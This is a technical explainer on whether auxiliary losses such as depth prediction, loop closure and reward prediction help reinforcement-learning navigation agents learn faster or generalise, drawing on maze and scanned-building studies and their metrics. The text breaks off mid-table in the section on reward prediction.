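# Depth prediction and other auxiliary losses in reinforcement-learning navigation: do they improve generalisation?

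## Auxiliary losses, navigation tasks and three tests of generalisation

An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective meant to shape a reinforcement-learning agent's internal features. In visual navigation, the agent has to find its way through a maze or a building from camera images. The auxiliary loss trains it to predict something else from the same images, such as the distance to the surfaces in view or whether it has already visited a place. The agent does not need these predictions in order to act, but researchers hope that learning to make them gives the network features that also help it navigate.

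Such a loss could make the agent learn faster, raise its final score in the places where it trained, or help it in places it has never been. Evidence for one of these effects is not automatically evidence for another, and telling them apart requires attention to how the agent learns and where it is tested.

### The agent and its reward

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an image $o_t$ and, in some tasks, the coordinates of its goal $g_t$. An encoder $E$, usually a convolutional network, turns the image into a feature vector $z_t$. A recurrent network (an LSTM or a GRU, two standard designs) then merges those features with a memory vector from the previous step:

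$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad h_t = f(z_t, g_t, h_{t-1})$$

The vector $h_t$ is the recurrent state, which the agent needs because a single view of a corridor is rarely enough to tell where the corridor is. Two small output layers take $h_t$ as input. One outputs the policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$, a probability for each available action, and the other outputs the value $V(h_t)$, an estimate of the return. The return is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each further step of delay.

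Actor-critic training adjusts both layers. The agent acts for $n$ steps, and the algorithm compares the outcome with the value layer's estimate:

$$A_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(h_{t+n}) - V(h_t)$$

The update makes action $a_t$ more probable if $A_t$ is positive, meaning that things went better than estimated, and less probable if $A_t$ is negative. It also moves $V(h_t)$ towards the observed total. A3C, which was used to train the early maze agents, and PPO, the usual choice in scanned buildings, both work this way. The corrections pass backwards through the recurrent network into the encoder, and in a plain agent nothing else trains the encoder.

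When an untrained agent is in a maze with one goal, almost every reward it receives is zero. Its value estimates soon settle near zero, so $A_t$ is near zero too, and the encoder barely changes until the agent happens to reach the goal. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* that features for recognising an approaching reward take a long time to train when rewards are rare. Desai and Lee, in *Auxiliary Tasks for Efficient Learning of Point-Goal Navigation*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the agent needs good features to choose good actions but can only learn those features from the feedback that good actions produce.

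Sparse rewards do not fully explain slow learning, though. Desai and Lee's agents receive a reward at every step, equal to the distance they have moved closer to the goal minus a small constant, yet those with colour cameras still learn slowly without an auxiliary loss. Desai and Lee also reproduce an earlier result in which such agents only narrowly beat agents without vision after about 70 million steps. Even a dense reward is only one number per step and does not identify which part of the image mattered. *DAVIS* (2026), a framework for humanoid robots that play football, adds that the reward gradient has to pass through the action network before it can shape the visual features. An auxiliary loss can reach those features more directly and provide far more information. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) gave their maze agent 64 depth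 targets per frame, one for each cell of a 4 × 16 grid.

### The combined objective

Each auxiliary problem gets its own small output network, a head, which reads the shared features. Training then minimises one sum:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta_E, \theta_f, \theta_\pi, \theta_V) + \sum_i \beta_i \, L_i(\theta_E, \theta_f, \phi_i)$$

Here $\theta_E$ and $\theta_f$ are the parameters of the encoder and the recurrent network, $\theta_\pi$ and $\theta_V$ those of the policy and value layers, and $\phi_i$ those of auxiliary head $i$. The weight $\beta_i$ sets how much that head counts. Differentiating shows which part of the network learns from what:

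$$\nabla_{\theta_E} L = \nabla_{\theta_E} L_{\text{RL}} + \sum_i \beta_i \nabla_{\theta_E} L_i$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_\pi} L = \nabla_{\theta_\pi} L_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \nabla_{\phi_i} L = \beta_i \nabla_{\phi_i} L_i$$

The encoder learns from reward and from every auxiliary task, while the policy layer learns only from reward and each auxiliary head learns only from its own task. A head that takes $z_t$ as input trains the encoder but not the recurrent network's parameters $\theta_f$, while a head that takes $h_t$ trains both. Mirowski and colleagues tried depth prediction with each input. The reward-prediction head of Jaderberg and colleagues takes the encoded features of three recent frames and bypasses the recurrent network.

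An auxiliary loss therefore affects the policy layer only indirectly, by changing the features that layer receives. This changes the agent's actions and the experience it gathers next, but not necessarily for the better. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that auxiliary tasks have a regularising effect that can reduce overfitting, but list the lack of theoretical guarantees and the need to tune the weight $\beta_i$ as drawbacks. They use "auxiliary task" only for a prediction with its own head and "auxiliary loss" for anything optimised alongside reward, so depth prediction is both. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, set the weight so that the auxiliary and reinforcement-learning losses started at about the same size, whereas Mirowski and colleagues drew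 their weights at random from short lists of candidates.

After training, an engineer can delete every auxiliary head without changing any action probability, because the agent computes actions from $o_t$ through $z_t$ and $h_t$ to $\pi$, and no auxiliary output enters that chain. The deployed agent also doesn't need the source of the training targets. *DAVIS* is an exception because its action network takes the predicted positions of objects as input, so those heads have to stay and its predictions are not auxiliary in the strict sense.

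### Self-supervised and privileged signals

Some auxiliary losses are self-supervised, meaning that their targets come from the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. In inverse dynamics, the head predicts which action the agent took between two observations, and the agent's log already contains that action. In reward prediction, the target is the logged reward. Because these losses need no other data, the same training could in principle run on a physical robot.

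Other targets are privileged, meaning that the training environment supplies them but the deployed agent never receives them. For example, one of Desai and Lee's heads predicts the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal, which a simulator can compute from its map of the building but an agent new to the building cannot.

Depth prediction is a borderline case. Mirowski and colleagues called it self-supervised in the second version of their paper's abstract. In the third version, they removed the word from the abstract but kept it in the conclusion. Their depth targets came from the simulator's Z-buffer, which stores the distances a graphics engine records while drawing a scene. The agent received only colour images, velocity, and its previous action and reward, so depth is a privileged signal by the definition above. The self-supervised label fits loop closure better in their set-up,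 because they computed the agent's position by adding up its velocity, which the agent received.

The looser usage has some merit, because a robot with a depth camera records depth just as it records colour, with no human annotator, so depth could be treated as one more channel of experience. Ye and colleagues took the stricter view and left depth prediction out because it needs additional supervision. This matters in practice because someone who can train only with a colour camera must get depth from another source before using a depth loss.

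### Mazes

Much of the early evidence comes from Labyrinth, a first-person 3D platform that DeepMind built on the game OpenArena. Its levels later appeared in the public release DeepMind Lab. The agent starts at a random spot, picks up apples worth 1 point each, and earns 10 points for reaching the goal. It then reappears somewhere else in the same maze and must find the goal again, repeating this until the episode ends.

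The navigation levels differ in what stays the same between episodes:

- **Fixed goal.** The walls and the goal never move, and only the starting point changes. Jaderberg and colleagues note that an agent could store the structure of such a maze in its network weights.
- **Random goal.** The walls stay put but the goal moves at the start of each episode. The best strategy is to search for the goal once and then use long-term knowledge of the layout to get back to it.
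- **Random layout.** A generator builds a new maze for every episode, so the agent has to explore each one from scratch.

Mirowski and colleagues trained and scored their agents on the fixed-goal and random-goal kinds, plus an I-shaped maze whose corridors also stay fixed.

### Scanned buildings

Later work moved to 3D scans of real interiors. Most of it uses the tasks defined in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's attempt to standardise the field.

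In PointGoal navigation, the agent must reach given coordinates, for example a point 5 metres ahead and 20 to the side, in a building it has not visited and has no map of. Ye and colleagues' agents have a colour camera and an ideal position sensor. They can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and an episode succeeds if the agent stops within 0.2 m of the goal. These details vary between papers. For example, *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses a success distance of 0.36 m.

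In ObjectGoal navigation, the agent receives a category such as "chair" and must find any instance of it. To do this, it needs to know what the object looks like and where people tend to keep it. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends counting a success when the agent stops within about 1 m of the object's surface, at a point where the object is visible or would be if the camera turned. Both tasks require an explicit stop action, so an agent that only passes the goal gets no credit.

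The scans come from collections such as Gibson (572 buildings) and Matterport3D (90), and the standard splits use different buildings for training and testing. Ye and colleagues trained in 72 Gibson houses and validated in 14 others.

### SPL and AUC

The usual score for these tasks is SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues proposed. A failed episode scores 0. A successful episode $i$ scores

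$$\min\left(1, \; \ell_i / p_i\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all test episodes, failures included. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m and the agent reaches the goal after 12.5 m. The episode scores 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If the agent fails its next episode, that one scores 0, and the SPL over the two is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

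An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, gets an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. SPL is therefore best read alongside the success rate. Batra and colleagues list further problems. An agent that travels 30 m and stops just outside the success radius gets zero, the same as one that never moved. SPL does not penalise turning on the spot. A detour of a given length also lowers the score less on a long route than on a short one, so SPL figures from different datasets are not comparable.

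In ObjectGoal navigation, $\ell_i$ is the distance to the nearest instance of the object. *StopWatch* (2026) objects that this reference assumes an agent that already knows where the object is, and adds a variant that uses the path of an exploring expert instead. The standard measure is still used, for example in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025), which compares one auxiliary task with six alternatives on success rate and SPL, among other measures.

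SPL measures an agent's performance at one point in training, while AUC, the area under the learning curve, summarises performance over the whole run. A higher AUC therefore does not by itself show a better final agent. For example, two agents might both climb steadily from 0 to an SPL of 0.6, with training time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If one reaches 0.6 only at the end, its AUC is 0.30. If the other reaches 0.6 halfway through and stays there, its AUC is 0.45, although the final agents are equally good.

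Papers also use "AUC" differently. Ye and colleagues rescale the axis as in this example, which keeps AUC between 0 and 1. Mirowski and colleagues report AUC in maze points, with values that reach the hundreds. Jaderberg and colleagues use "AUC" for the area under a different curve, which shows how robust an agent is to hyperparameter settings, and call the area under the learning curve "data efficiency".

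### Three tests of generalisation

"Generalises" can mean at least three things for a navigation agent, in rising order of difficulty.

One test gives the agent **a new start or goal in a known layout**. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) counts the training environment with different initial states as a legitimate kind of test environment. Fixed-goal mazes test new starts and random-goal mazes test new goals, but neither tests new walls. Anderson and colleagues want every paper to report how much exposure an agent has had to its test environment. They cite the 2016 maze agent as an example of the highest exposure, where training and testing share the same environment.

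In a test on **an unseen layout from the same family**, the agent meets a new maze from the same generator, or a building that the researchers held back from the same collection of scans. Success depends heavily on the number of training layouts. In *CoinRun*, a platform game with generated levels, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. Seventy-two houses look like very few by that standard, but the numbers are not directly comparable because houses differ from game levels and each contains many possible routes.

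Some tests move the agent to **a new simulator, visual domain or task**, such as from cartoonish rooms to photographic ones, from simulation to a physical robot, or from finding coordinates to finding objects. These changes can be tested separately. *DeRep* (2026) trains navigation policies on depth images and tests them on tilted and concave obstacles that were absent from training, which change the geometry the agent has to deal with. It also tests them in familiar environments with noise and missing pixels in the images, which change only the agent's input.

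### A higher score or a smaller gap

The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss in performance between familiar and unfamiliar places. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test})$$

where $R$ is the average return. The same subtraction works for SPL. An auxiliary loss can raise the test score without shrinking this gap, as some invented SPL figures show:

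| Agent | Training steps | Training buildings | Unseen buildings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without auxiliary loss | 40 million | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| With auxiliary loss | 40 million | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Without auxiliary loss | 160 million | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

At 40 million steps, the auxiliary loss adds 0.18 to the score in unseen buildings, which is useful if training has to stop there. But it also slightly widens the gap between training and unseen-building scores, and the plain agent reaches the same two scores after training for four times as long. In this example, the loss only reduces the training experience needed. If the plain agent had instead levelled off at 0.80 in training buildings and 0.60 in unseen ones, a gap of 0.20, the auxiliary loss would have improved generalisation, because its agent would have scored higher in unseen buildings at the same training score.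 Comparing test scores at one fixed step count can't distinguish these cases. That requires scores from both sets of buildings, and either a comparison at equal training scores or runs long enough for both agents' scores to level off.

The gap cannot replace the test score, because a random policy does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that some games have a small gap only because training and test scores are both poor. The gap also changes if the test buildings are easier or harder than the training ones. The survey recommends putting test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties.

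In random-layout mazes, if the generator almost never repeats a layout, every training episode takes place in a maze the agent has not seen, so the generalisation gap is close to zero for every agent, good or bad. An auxiliary loss that raises the score in such mazes has improved performance on unseen layouts, but not by closing a gap, and it may only have helped the agent reach the same skill sooner.

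## The case for predicting depth and loop closure

Mirowski and colleagues made the early case for depth and loop-closure losses in navigation. Robots have usually navigated by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which hand-designed components build a map and track the robot's position on it. Their agent, which was trained to navigate mazes, had no such components. They hoped it would learn the same abilities by maximising reward, provided that training also gave it denser feedback about space.

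An auxiliary task suits this purpose if the network can learn it from less experience than it needs to learn navigation, since otherwise the features develop too late to help. The task should also need little extra computation. Depth prediction seemed to meet both conditions. Depth describes the obstacles and free space around the agent, and earlier work had shown that a network can estimate it from a single image. Mirowski's team cared about how learning to predict depth affected the shared features, and little about how accurate the predictions were.

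### The agent and its heads

The main agent, Nav A3C, receives an 84 × 84 colour image, which its encoder turns into 256 features. An LSTM of 64 or 128 units takes those features and the reward from the previous step. A second LSTM, of 256 units, takes the first LSTM's output, the previous action and six numbers for the agent's velocity. The policy and value layers take input only from this second LSTM. Mirowski and colleagues guessed that the first LSTM would learn to associate rewards with what the agent was seeing, and that the second would use those associations as context for choosing actions.

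They attached up to three auxiliary heads to this network, each with one hidden layer of 128 units:

- **D1** predicts depth from the encoder's features.
- **D2** predicts the same depth grid from the top LSTM.
- **L** predicts loop closure from the top LSTM.

D1 therefore trains only the encoder, while D2 and L also train both LSTMs. The weight was 3.33, 10 or 33 for D1, and 1, 3.33 or 10 for D2 and L.

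Two simpler agents served as baselines. LSTM A3C has a single LSTM and receives only images, with no velocity, previous action or previous reward. FF A3C has no memory.

### Depth as 64 classification problems

The depth target starts as the simulator's Z-buffer, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 255. Mirowski and colleagues cropped much of the floor and ceiling, which carry little useful depth information, and reduced the rest to a 4 × 16 grid. They then divided each value by 255, raised it to the tenth power and sorted the result into eight bands. The lowest band runs from 0 to 0.05 and the highest from 0.8 to 1, with six bands of equal width in between.

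The tenth power makes these bands very uneven on the original scale. Raw values from 0 to 188 fall in the first band, while the last band covers only 250 to 255. The aim was to spread the training examples evenly over the eight classes and give more attention to distant surfaces.

For each cell $i$, the head outputs a probability $p_i(b)$ for every band $b$. With $b_i$ as the true band, the cross-entropy loss is, up to a constant factor,

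$$L_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{64} \log p_i(b_i)$$

A head that spreads its probability evenly over the eight bands has a cross-entropy loss of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ for a cell. If it puts 0.9 on the right band, the loss falls to about 0.11.

Classifying depth into bands works better than regression when the image leaves two depths plausible. In regression, the head outputs one number per cell and is trained to minimise the squared error. Suppose a cell lies on the edge of a doorway, and its scaled depth is equally likely to be 0.1 (the door frame) or 0.9 (the corridor behind it). The expected squared error is smallest at 0.5, where there is no surface. A classifier can instead put half its probability on each of the two correct bands. However, its cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the bands. If the probability on the true band is the same, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability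 is on nearby bands or distant ones.

An agent with a D1 classification head did better than one with a D1 regression head on the large maze with a moving goal, and the other mazes gave the same result. The comparison does not show why. Uncertainty about depth at edges is one possible reason, but the authors also expected classification, as the coarser problem, to be quicker to learn and so to produce useful features earlier.

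### What counts as closing a loop

The loop-closure target depends on the agent's position $p_t$, which the training code computes by adding up velocity over the episode. The label $l_t$ is 1 if the agent is close to somewhere it has been before and was far from its present position at some time in between:

$$l_t = 1 \iff \text{there are } t' < t'' < t \text{ with } \lVert p_t - p_{t'} \rVert \le \eta_1 \text{ and } \lVert p_t - p_{t''} \rVert \ge \eta_2$$

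The thresholds are $\eta_1 = 1$ maze square and $\eta_2 = 2$ squares. Without the second condition, nearly every step would count as a loop closure, because the agent is always close to where it was a moment ago.

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0), walks round a block through (3, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 2), and comes back down to (0, 0.5). It is now half a square from its starting point, and at (3, 2) it was about 3.4 squares from its current position. Both conditions hold, so the label is 1. If the agent instead walks from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) and back to (0.5, 0), it again ends half a square from the start, but the label is 0 because it was never more than one square from its final position.

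The loop-closure label marks any return after the agent has moved well away, whether or not its path forms a loop. An agent that walks down a corridor to (3, 0), turns round and comes back to (0.5, 0) also gets the label.

If $q_t$ is the predicted probability of a return, the loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no question:

$$L_L = -\,l_t \log q_t - (1 - l_t)\log(1 - q_t)$$

The agent receives its velocity but never its position. To predict the loop-closure label, the network must either use its recurrent state to track where the agent has been or recognise the view. Mirowski and colleagues hoped it would do the first, which they call implicit velocity integration.

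The agent did learn the task. Over 100 test episodes in the large random-goal maze, an agent with D1 and L reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted returns that are real) and recall (the share of real returns that the head detects), so a perfect score is 1. In the published example trajectory, false alarms occurred when the agent was a few squares away from a true return.

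### Results in five mazes

The experiments used five mazes, with separate training runs in each. Static 1 and Static 2 have fixed goals, while Random Goal 1 and Random Goal 2 have random goals. The mazes numbered 1 measure 5 × 10 squares and those numbered 2 measure 9 × 15. In the fifth, the I-maze, the agent starts in a central corridor and the goal is hidden in an alcove at the end of one of four arms. The choice of arm changes between episodes.

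For each agent and maze, Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 training runs with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the loss weights, and averaged the best five. A run lasted up to 100 million environment steps, or 25 million decisions, because the agent repeated each action four times.

Averaging five runs out of 64 measures how well a tuned agent can do but reveals little about a typical run. The paper partly addresses this by ranking all 64 runs by AUC on three of the mazes. AUC stayed high further down the ranking for agents with auxiliary losses, so their advantage did not depend on a few lucky runs.

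The cleanest comparison adds losses to Nav A3C and leaves its architecture and inputs alone. These are the AUC values, in maze points:

| Maze | No auxiliary loss | D1 | D2 | D1 + D2 | D1 + D2 + L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 196.7 | 203.5 | 197.2 | 199.9 |
| Static 1 | 60.1 | 103.2 | 104.3 | 100.3 | 102.3 |
| Static 2 | 59.9 | 153.1 | 157.6 | 151.6 | 156.1 |
| Random Goal 1 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
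| Random Goal 2 | 37.0 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 75.1 | 78.5 |

D2 multiplied the AUC by about 2.6 on Static 2 and 2.2 on Random Goal 2. Its smallest effect was a 42% increase on the I-maze. An agent with a reward-prediction loss also beat the plain agent on four of the five mazes, but by less than D2 did.

Moving the depth head from the encoder (D1) to the top LSTM (D2) helped most in mazes where the goal moves. D1 alone achieved at least 95% of D2's gain on the two static mazes, but less than half on Random Goal 1 and about two thirds on Random Goal 2. The reason may be that an agent needs little more than good visual features to reach a fixed goal, but also needs a well-trained memory when the goal moves. These results can't confirm that explanation, but the effect of adding depth prediction does vary noticeably with where the head is attached.

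Using both depth heads was worse than using D2 alone on every maze. Tuning may explain this, because a second head adds another loss weight to choose and the number of runs stayed at 64. But L also adds a loss weight, and AUC rose slightly when L was added to the two depth heads.

That rise is also the best available measure of what loop closure contributes. Adding L to D1 + D2 raised the AUC on all five mazes, by 3.4 points on Random Goal 2 (from 75.1 to 78.5) and by 1.0 to 4.5 points on the others. These gains are small and come without error bars. The two depth heads had already added 38.1 points on Random Goal 2. D2 alone beat the full combination on all five mazes in both AUC and final score.

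Loop-closure prediction might help an agent more if it has no depth loss. Mirowski's team trained Nav A3C with loop closure as its only auxiliary loss, but their AUC tables omit that agent. In the published numbers, almost all the support for these losses is for depth prediction.

### Reward clipping

The comparison is imperfect because the agents without auxiliary losses trained on clipped rewards, while the depth agents in the table trained on unclipped ones. Clipping multiplied each reward by 0.3 or 0.5 and capped the result at 1, so an apple counted for 0.3 or 0.5 and a goal for 1. A goal was therefore worth only two or three apples during training instead of ten, which gave those agents less reason to leave the apples and head for the goal.

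Mirowski and colleagues clipped the plain agents' rewards because those agents became unstable and scored worse without clipping. This gave the baseline its better setting, which is fair for comparing complete training recipes but less useful for finding out why depth prediction works. Some of the rise from 59.9 to 157.6 on Static 2 may come from training on unclipped rewards, which the depth loss made possible by keeping learning stable. That would be a real benefit of the loss, but it would have little to do with the agent understanding geometry.

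### Final scores and a sense of position

The main results table gives final scores for the depth agents and the two simpler baselines, but not for Nav A3C without auxiliary losses. The scores below are averages over the best five runs. Position accuracy comes from the single best agent of each kind.

| Maze | Score, LSTM A3C | Score, Nav A3C + D2 | D2 score as % of human | Position accuracy, LSTM A3C | Position accuracy, Nav A3C + D2 |
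|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 244 | 268 | not given | 87.8% | 62.3% |
| Static 1 | 98 | 119 | 125% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Static 2 | 153 | 200 | 116% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Random Goal 1 | 65 | 96 | 91% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Random Goal 2 | 57 | 103 | 59% | 33.4% | 72.4% |

The human scores came from a professional game player. The D2 agents beat that player on both static mazes and came close on the small random-goal maze, but reached 59% of the player's score on the large one.

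To measure position accuracy, Mirowski and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's current square from its recurrent state. The classifier's errors did not feed back into the agent, so the classifier could only use information already in that state. Random Goal 1 has 50 squares, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The classifier was right 85.5% of the time for the D2 agent and about 51% of the time for both baselines.

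Depth prediction may have helped the agent learn where it was, but so may its velocity input. Nav A3C receives its velocity, from which a recurrent network can work out how far it has moved, and LSTM A3C does not. The position results include no Nav A3C agent without auxiliary losses, so they can't separate the two effects.

Position accuracy and score don't always go together either. In the I-maze, the D2 agent scored higher than LSTM A3C although its position was much harder to decode. The authors' explanation is that opposite arms of the maze look nearly the same and call for the same sequence of turns, so a good policy doesn't need to distinguish them. They found some support for this in a related agent with D1 and L, whose recurrent states fell into two main clusters, one for each pair of opposite arms, whereas those of LSTM A3C formed four.

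Predicting loop closure may have improved the agent's sense of position without improving its score. On Random Goal 2, the best agent with all three heads had a position accuracy of 81.5% and a score of 102, while the best D2 agent had an accuracy of 72.4% and a score of 109. This is weak evidence because it compares only one agent of each kind.

Two further tests involved no real navigation. In one, the agent collects apples and avoids lemons in an open arena. In the other, it must pass a lemon and climb a stairway to reach a melon. Depth prediction beat plain Nav A3C here too, and did about as well as reward prediction. Mirowski's team took this as a sign that depth prediction is useful beyond navigation. The result also suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from a dense training signal, since neither task needs much knowledge of routes.

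### Depth as a loss or as an input

Predicting depth helped the Nav A3C agent more than receiving it as input. When Mirowski and colleagues added a channel of true depth to the agent's colour image, it did worse than an agent that saw only colour and had to predict depth by regression, even though regression was the weaker of the two depth losses.

Giving the agent depth as an extra input adds information but no feedback, so the filters that process the depth channel still have to learn from reward alone. Predicting depth instead adds a loss that trains the features at every step, even when the agent rarely finds the goal. If this explanation is right, the advantage of predicting depth over using it as an input should be largest early in training, when rewards are scarce.

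*Habitat* (2019), which introduced a simulator for scanned buildings, compared PointGoal agents after 75 million training steps without any auxiliary loss. In unseen Gibson buildings, SPL was 0.46 with colour input, 0.70 with colour and depth, and 0.79 with depth alone. Depth was clearly a valuable input, but adding colour to it lowered the score. *Habitat* attributes this to overfitting, because houses differ much more in appearance than in the kind of free space they contain. The earlier maze comparison only tested depth together with colour, so it may have underestimated the value of depth as an input.

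Desai and Lee provide a more direct comparison, also in unseen Gibson buildings. After 5 million steps, a colour agent with a depth loss had an SPL of 0.356, compared with 0.537 for an agent with a depth sensor and no auxiliary loss. By 25 million steps the colour agent had the higher SPL (0.747 against 0.705), although the agent with the sensor still succeeded more often (92.1% against 86.8%). This order is the reverse of what the feedback account predicts. But their agents receive a reward at every step, so they never go through the long stretches without feedback that the maze agents do.

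Their strongest evidence for the 2016 argument comes from an agent that had both a depth sensor and a depth-prediction loss. The agent had to predict a coarse version of its own input, so the loss gave it no new information. Its SPL after 25 million steps was still 0.788, compared with 0.705 without the loss, though its success rate did not improve. A depth loss can evidently help as a training signal even when the agent already has depth data.

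Another reason to prefer the loss is that colour carries information that depth does not. In *GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for training robots from camera images, a policy with colour input learned to avoid a yellow patch on the floor that carried a penalty, while a depth-only policy walked through it. But colour can also mislead. In *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026), a robot-control model with colour input often mistook shadows for obstacles, while a version with depth input trained on the same 12 simulated environments did not. An agent with colour input and a depth loss can still see the yellow patch, and it gets some training in telling shadows from solid objects. The *GaussGym* experiments modestly support this combination, since performance fell when the researchers stopped training their policy to predict the geometry around the robot.

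### Faster learning or a better agent

Mirowski and colleagues claim that auxiliary losses do "more than simply accelerate training". They conclude from their learning curves that the losses mainly speed up learning on the static mazes and produce a "substantial and lasting" gain on the random-goal mazes.

Dividing AUC by final score gives a rough measure of how early an agent reaches its final level, with a ratio close to 1 indicating that it did so early. On Static 2, the ratio is 0.79 for the D2 agent and 0.30 for LSTM A3C, which therefore improved mostly late in training. On Random Goal 1, the ratios are nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.72, so the D2 agent's advantage there is mostly a higher final score. This fits the authors' interpretation, but a curve that looks level may still rise later, and only longer training can rule that out.

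They ran such a test on Random Goal 2. Their reasoning was that a depth loss gives the network about twice as many gradient updates per frame, so they gave the baseline twice as many frames:

| Frames | Score, LSTM A3C | Score, Nav A3C + D2 | Position accuracy, LSTM A3C | Position accuracy, Nav A3C + D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 57 | 103 | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| 240 million | 90 | 114 | 64.1% | 80.6% |

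LSTM A3C scored 90 points after twice as much training as the D2 agent, which scored 103. The extra updates alone therefore don't explain the D2 agent's lead. This is the main evidence for the claim, but it has two serious weaknesses.

One problem is the choice of baseline. The two agents differ in the depth loss, but also in the second LSTM, the extra inputs and the reward clipping. LSTM A3C had an AUC of 37.5 in this maze and Nav A3C without auxiliary losses had 37.0, which suggests that the architecture and inputs did not matter much by themselves, at least in runs of normal length. But the experiment does not show how plain Nav A3C would have done with 240 million frames. It might have learned to use its velocity input only later in training.

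The other weakness is that doubling the training is a lenient test. If the depth loss made learning three or four times as fast and changed nothing else, the baseline would still be behind after twice the training. Desai and Lee's agents with auxiliary losses showed speed-ups at least that large, matching or beating their baselines with a fifth of the experience. The gap between the two maze agents was also closing, from 46 points to 24, because LSTM A3C gained 33 points from the extra training and the D2 agent gained only 11. Showing that the depth loss produces a better final agent would have required training a plain Nav A3C until its score stopped rising.

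The 2016 results are strong evidence that the auxiliary losses speed up learning. Agents trained with these losses scored higher within a fixed training budget, but the results don't establish whether they would still score higher with unlimited training.

### New starts and goals in a familiar maze

The five mazes did not include the random-layout levels that Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) describe in *DeepMind Lab*, so the results show only the easiest kind of generalisation, to a new start or goal in a known layout. The generalisation gap also can't be measured without a set of held-out mazes.

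The agent has to find out where the goal is in each episode of the large maze, but it has almost certainly practised reaching that square before. The maze has 135 squares, and a run of 25 million decisions contains at least 2,300 episodes of 10,800 steps. If the goal is equally likely to appear on any square, each position comes up about 17 times during training. Even an agent without memory, such as FF A3C, can store a lot about a fixed maze. A linear classifier could identify that agent's position in Static 1 from a single frame's features 64.3% of the time, which Mirowski and colleagues took as a sign that the encoder had memorised the maze in its weights.

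The random-goal mazes test whether the agent can remember a goal within an episode. On Random Goal 1, the best D2 agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to find the goal the first time and 7.1 seconds on later visits, so it was clearly using what it had learned about the goal's location. On Random Goal 2, it returned to the goal hardly any faster than it had first found it, taking 15.0 seconds compared with 15.4. It still had a higher average score there than the memoryless agent, presumably because it searched well, although it failed to reach the goal in 21 of 100 test episodes, compared with 7 for the memoryless agent.

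The authors expected mazes with new layouts to strain the limited memory of their stacked LSTMs. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) later tested a simplified version of the agent on unseen mazes and found no sign that it used what it had learned about the mazes' layouts.

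## The case for predicting reward and controlling pixels

Mirowski and colleagues chose depth because they expected a navigating agent to need geometry. At about the same time, Jaderberg and colleagues, also at DeepMind, made a more general proposal. They argued that the most useful features are those that show when reward is coming and what the agent's actions can change. An agent can learn these features from the images, actions and rewards it already records, without a depth map or other extra signal.

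The emphasis on control comes from a hypothesis that an agent that can flexibly control its future experience can also achieve any goal it is given. Jaderberg and colleagues give the example of a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pull a red object closer, move towards it, or cry until a parent brings it. These skills will be useful for other goals later, and the baby would not gain them by learning to reproduce the red in an image.

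UNREAL (UNsupervised REinforcement and Auxiliary Learning) is an A3C agent with one 256-unit LSTM, which receives the encoded image, the previous action and the previous reward, but no velocity. Training adds reward prediction, pixel control and value replay.

All three use a replay buffer that stores the agent's latest 2,000 steps, a little over two minutes of play at 15 decisions per second. Plain A3C learns from each stretch of experience once and then discards it. UNREAL trains its policy the same way, but after every 20 steps it also draws old sequences from the buffer to train on the additional losses.

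### Reward prediction and balanced sampling

The reward-prediction head receives three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. If $c_\tau$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RP}} = -\log p(c_\tau \mid o_{\tau-3}, o_{\tau-2}, o_{\tau-1})$$

The inputs exclude the frame in which the reward arrives, so the head has to predict the reward from the approach to an apple or a goal. The head has no access to the recurrent state. Jaderberg and colleagues kept the problem simple in time, with a short history and only the immediate reward to predict, so that the encoder would quickly learn which sights precede a reward.

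Most steps bring no reward, so UNREAL splits the buffer into rewarding and non-rewarding moments and samples the two groups equally often. If 1% of steps bring a reward, and the reward is always positive, the buffer holds about 20 rewarding moments, and the agent trains the reward-prediction head on 100 sequences in the time it takes to refill the buffer.

| | Uniform sampling | Balanced sampling |
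|---|---|---|
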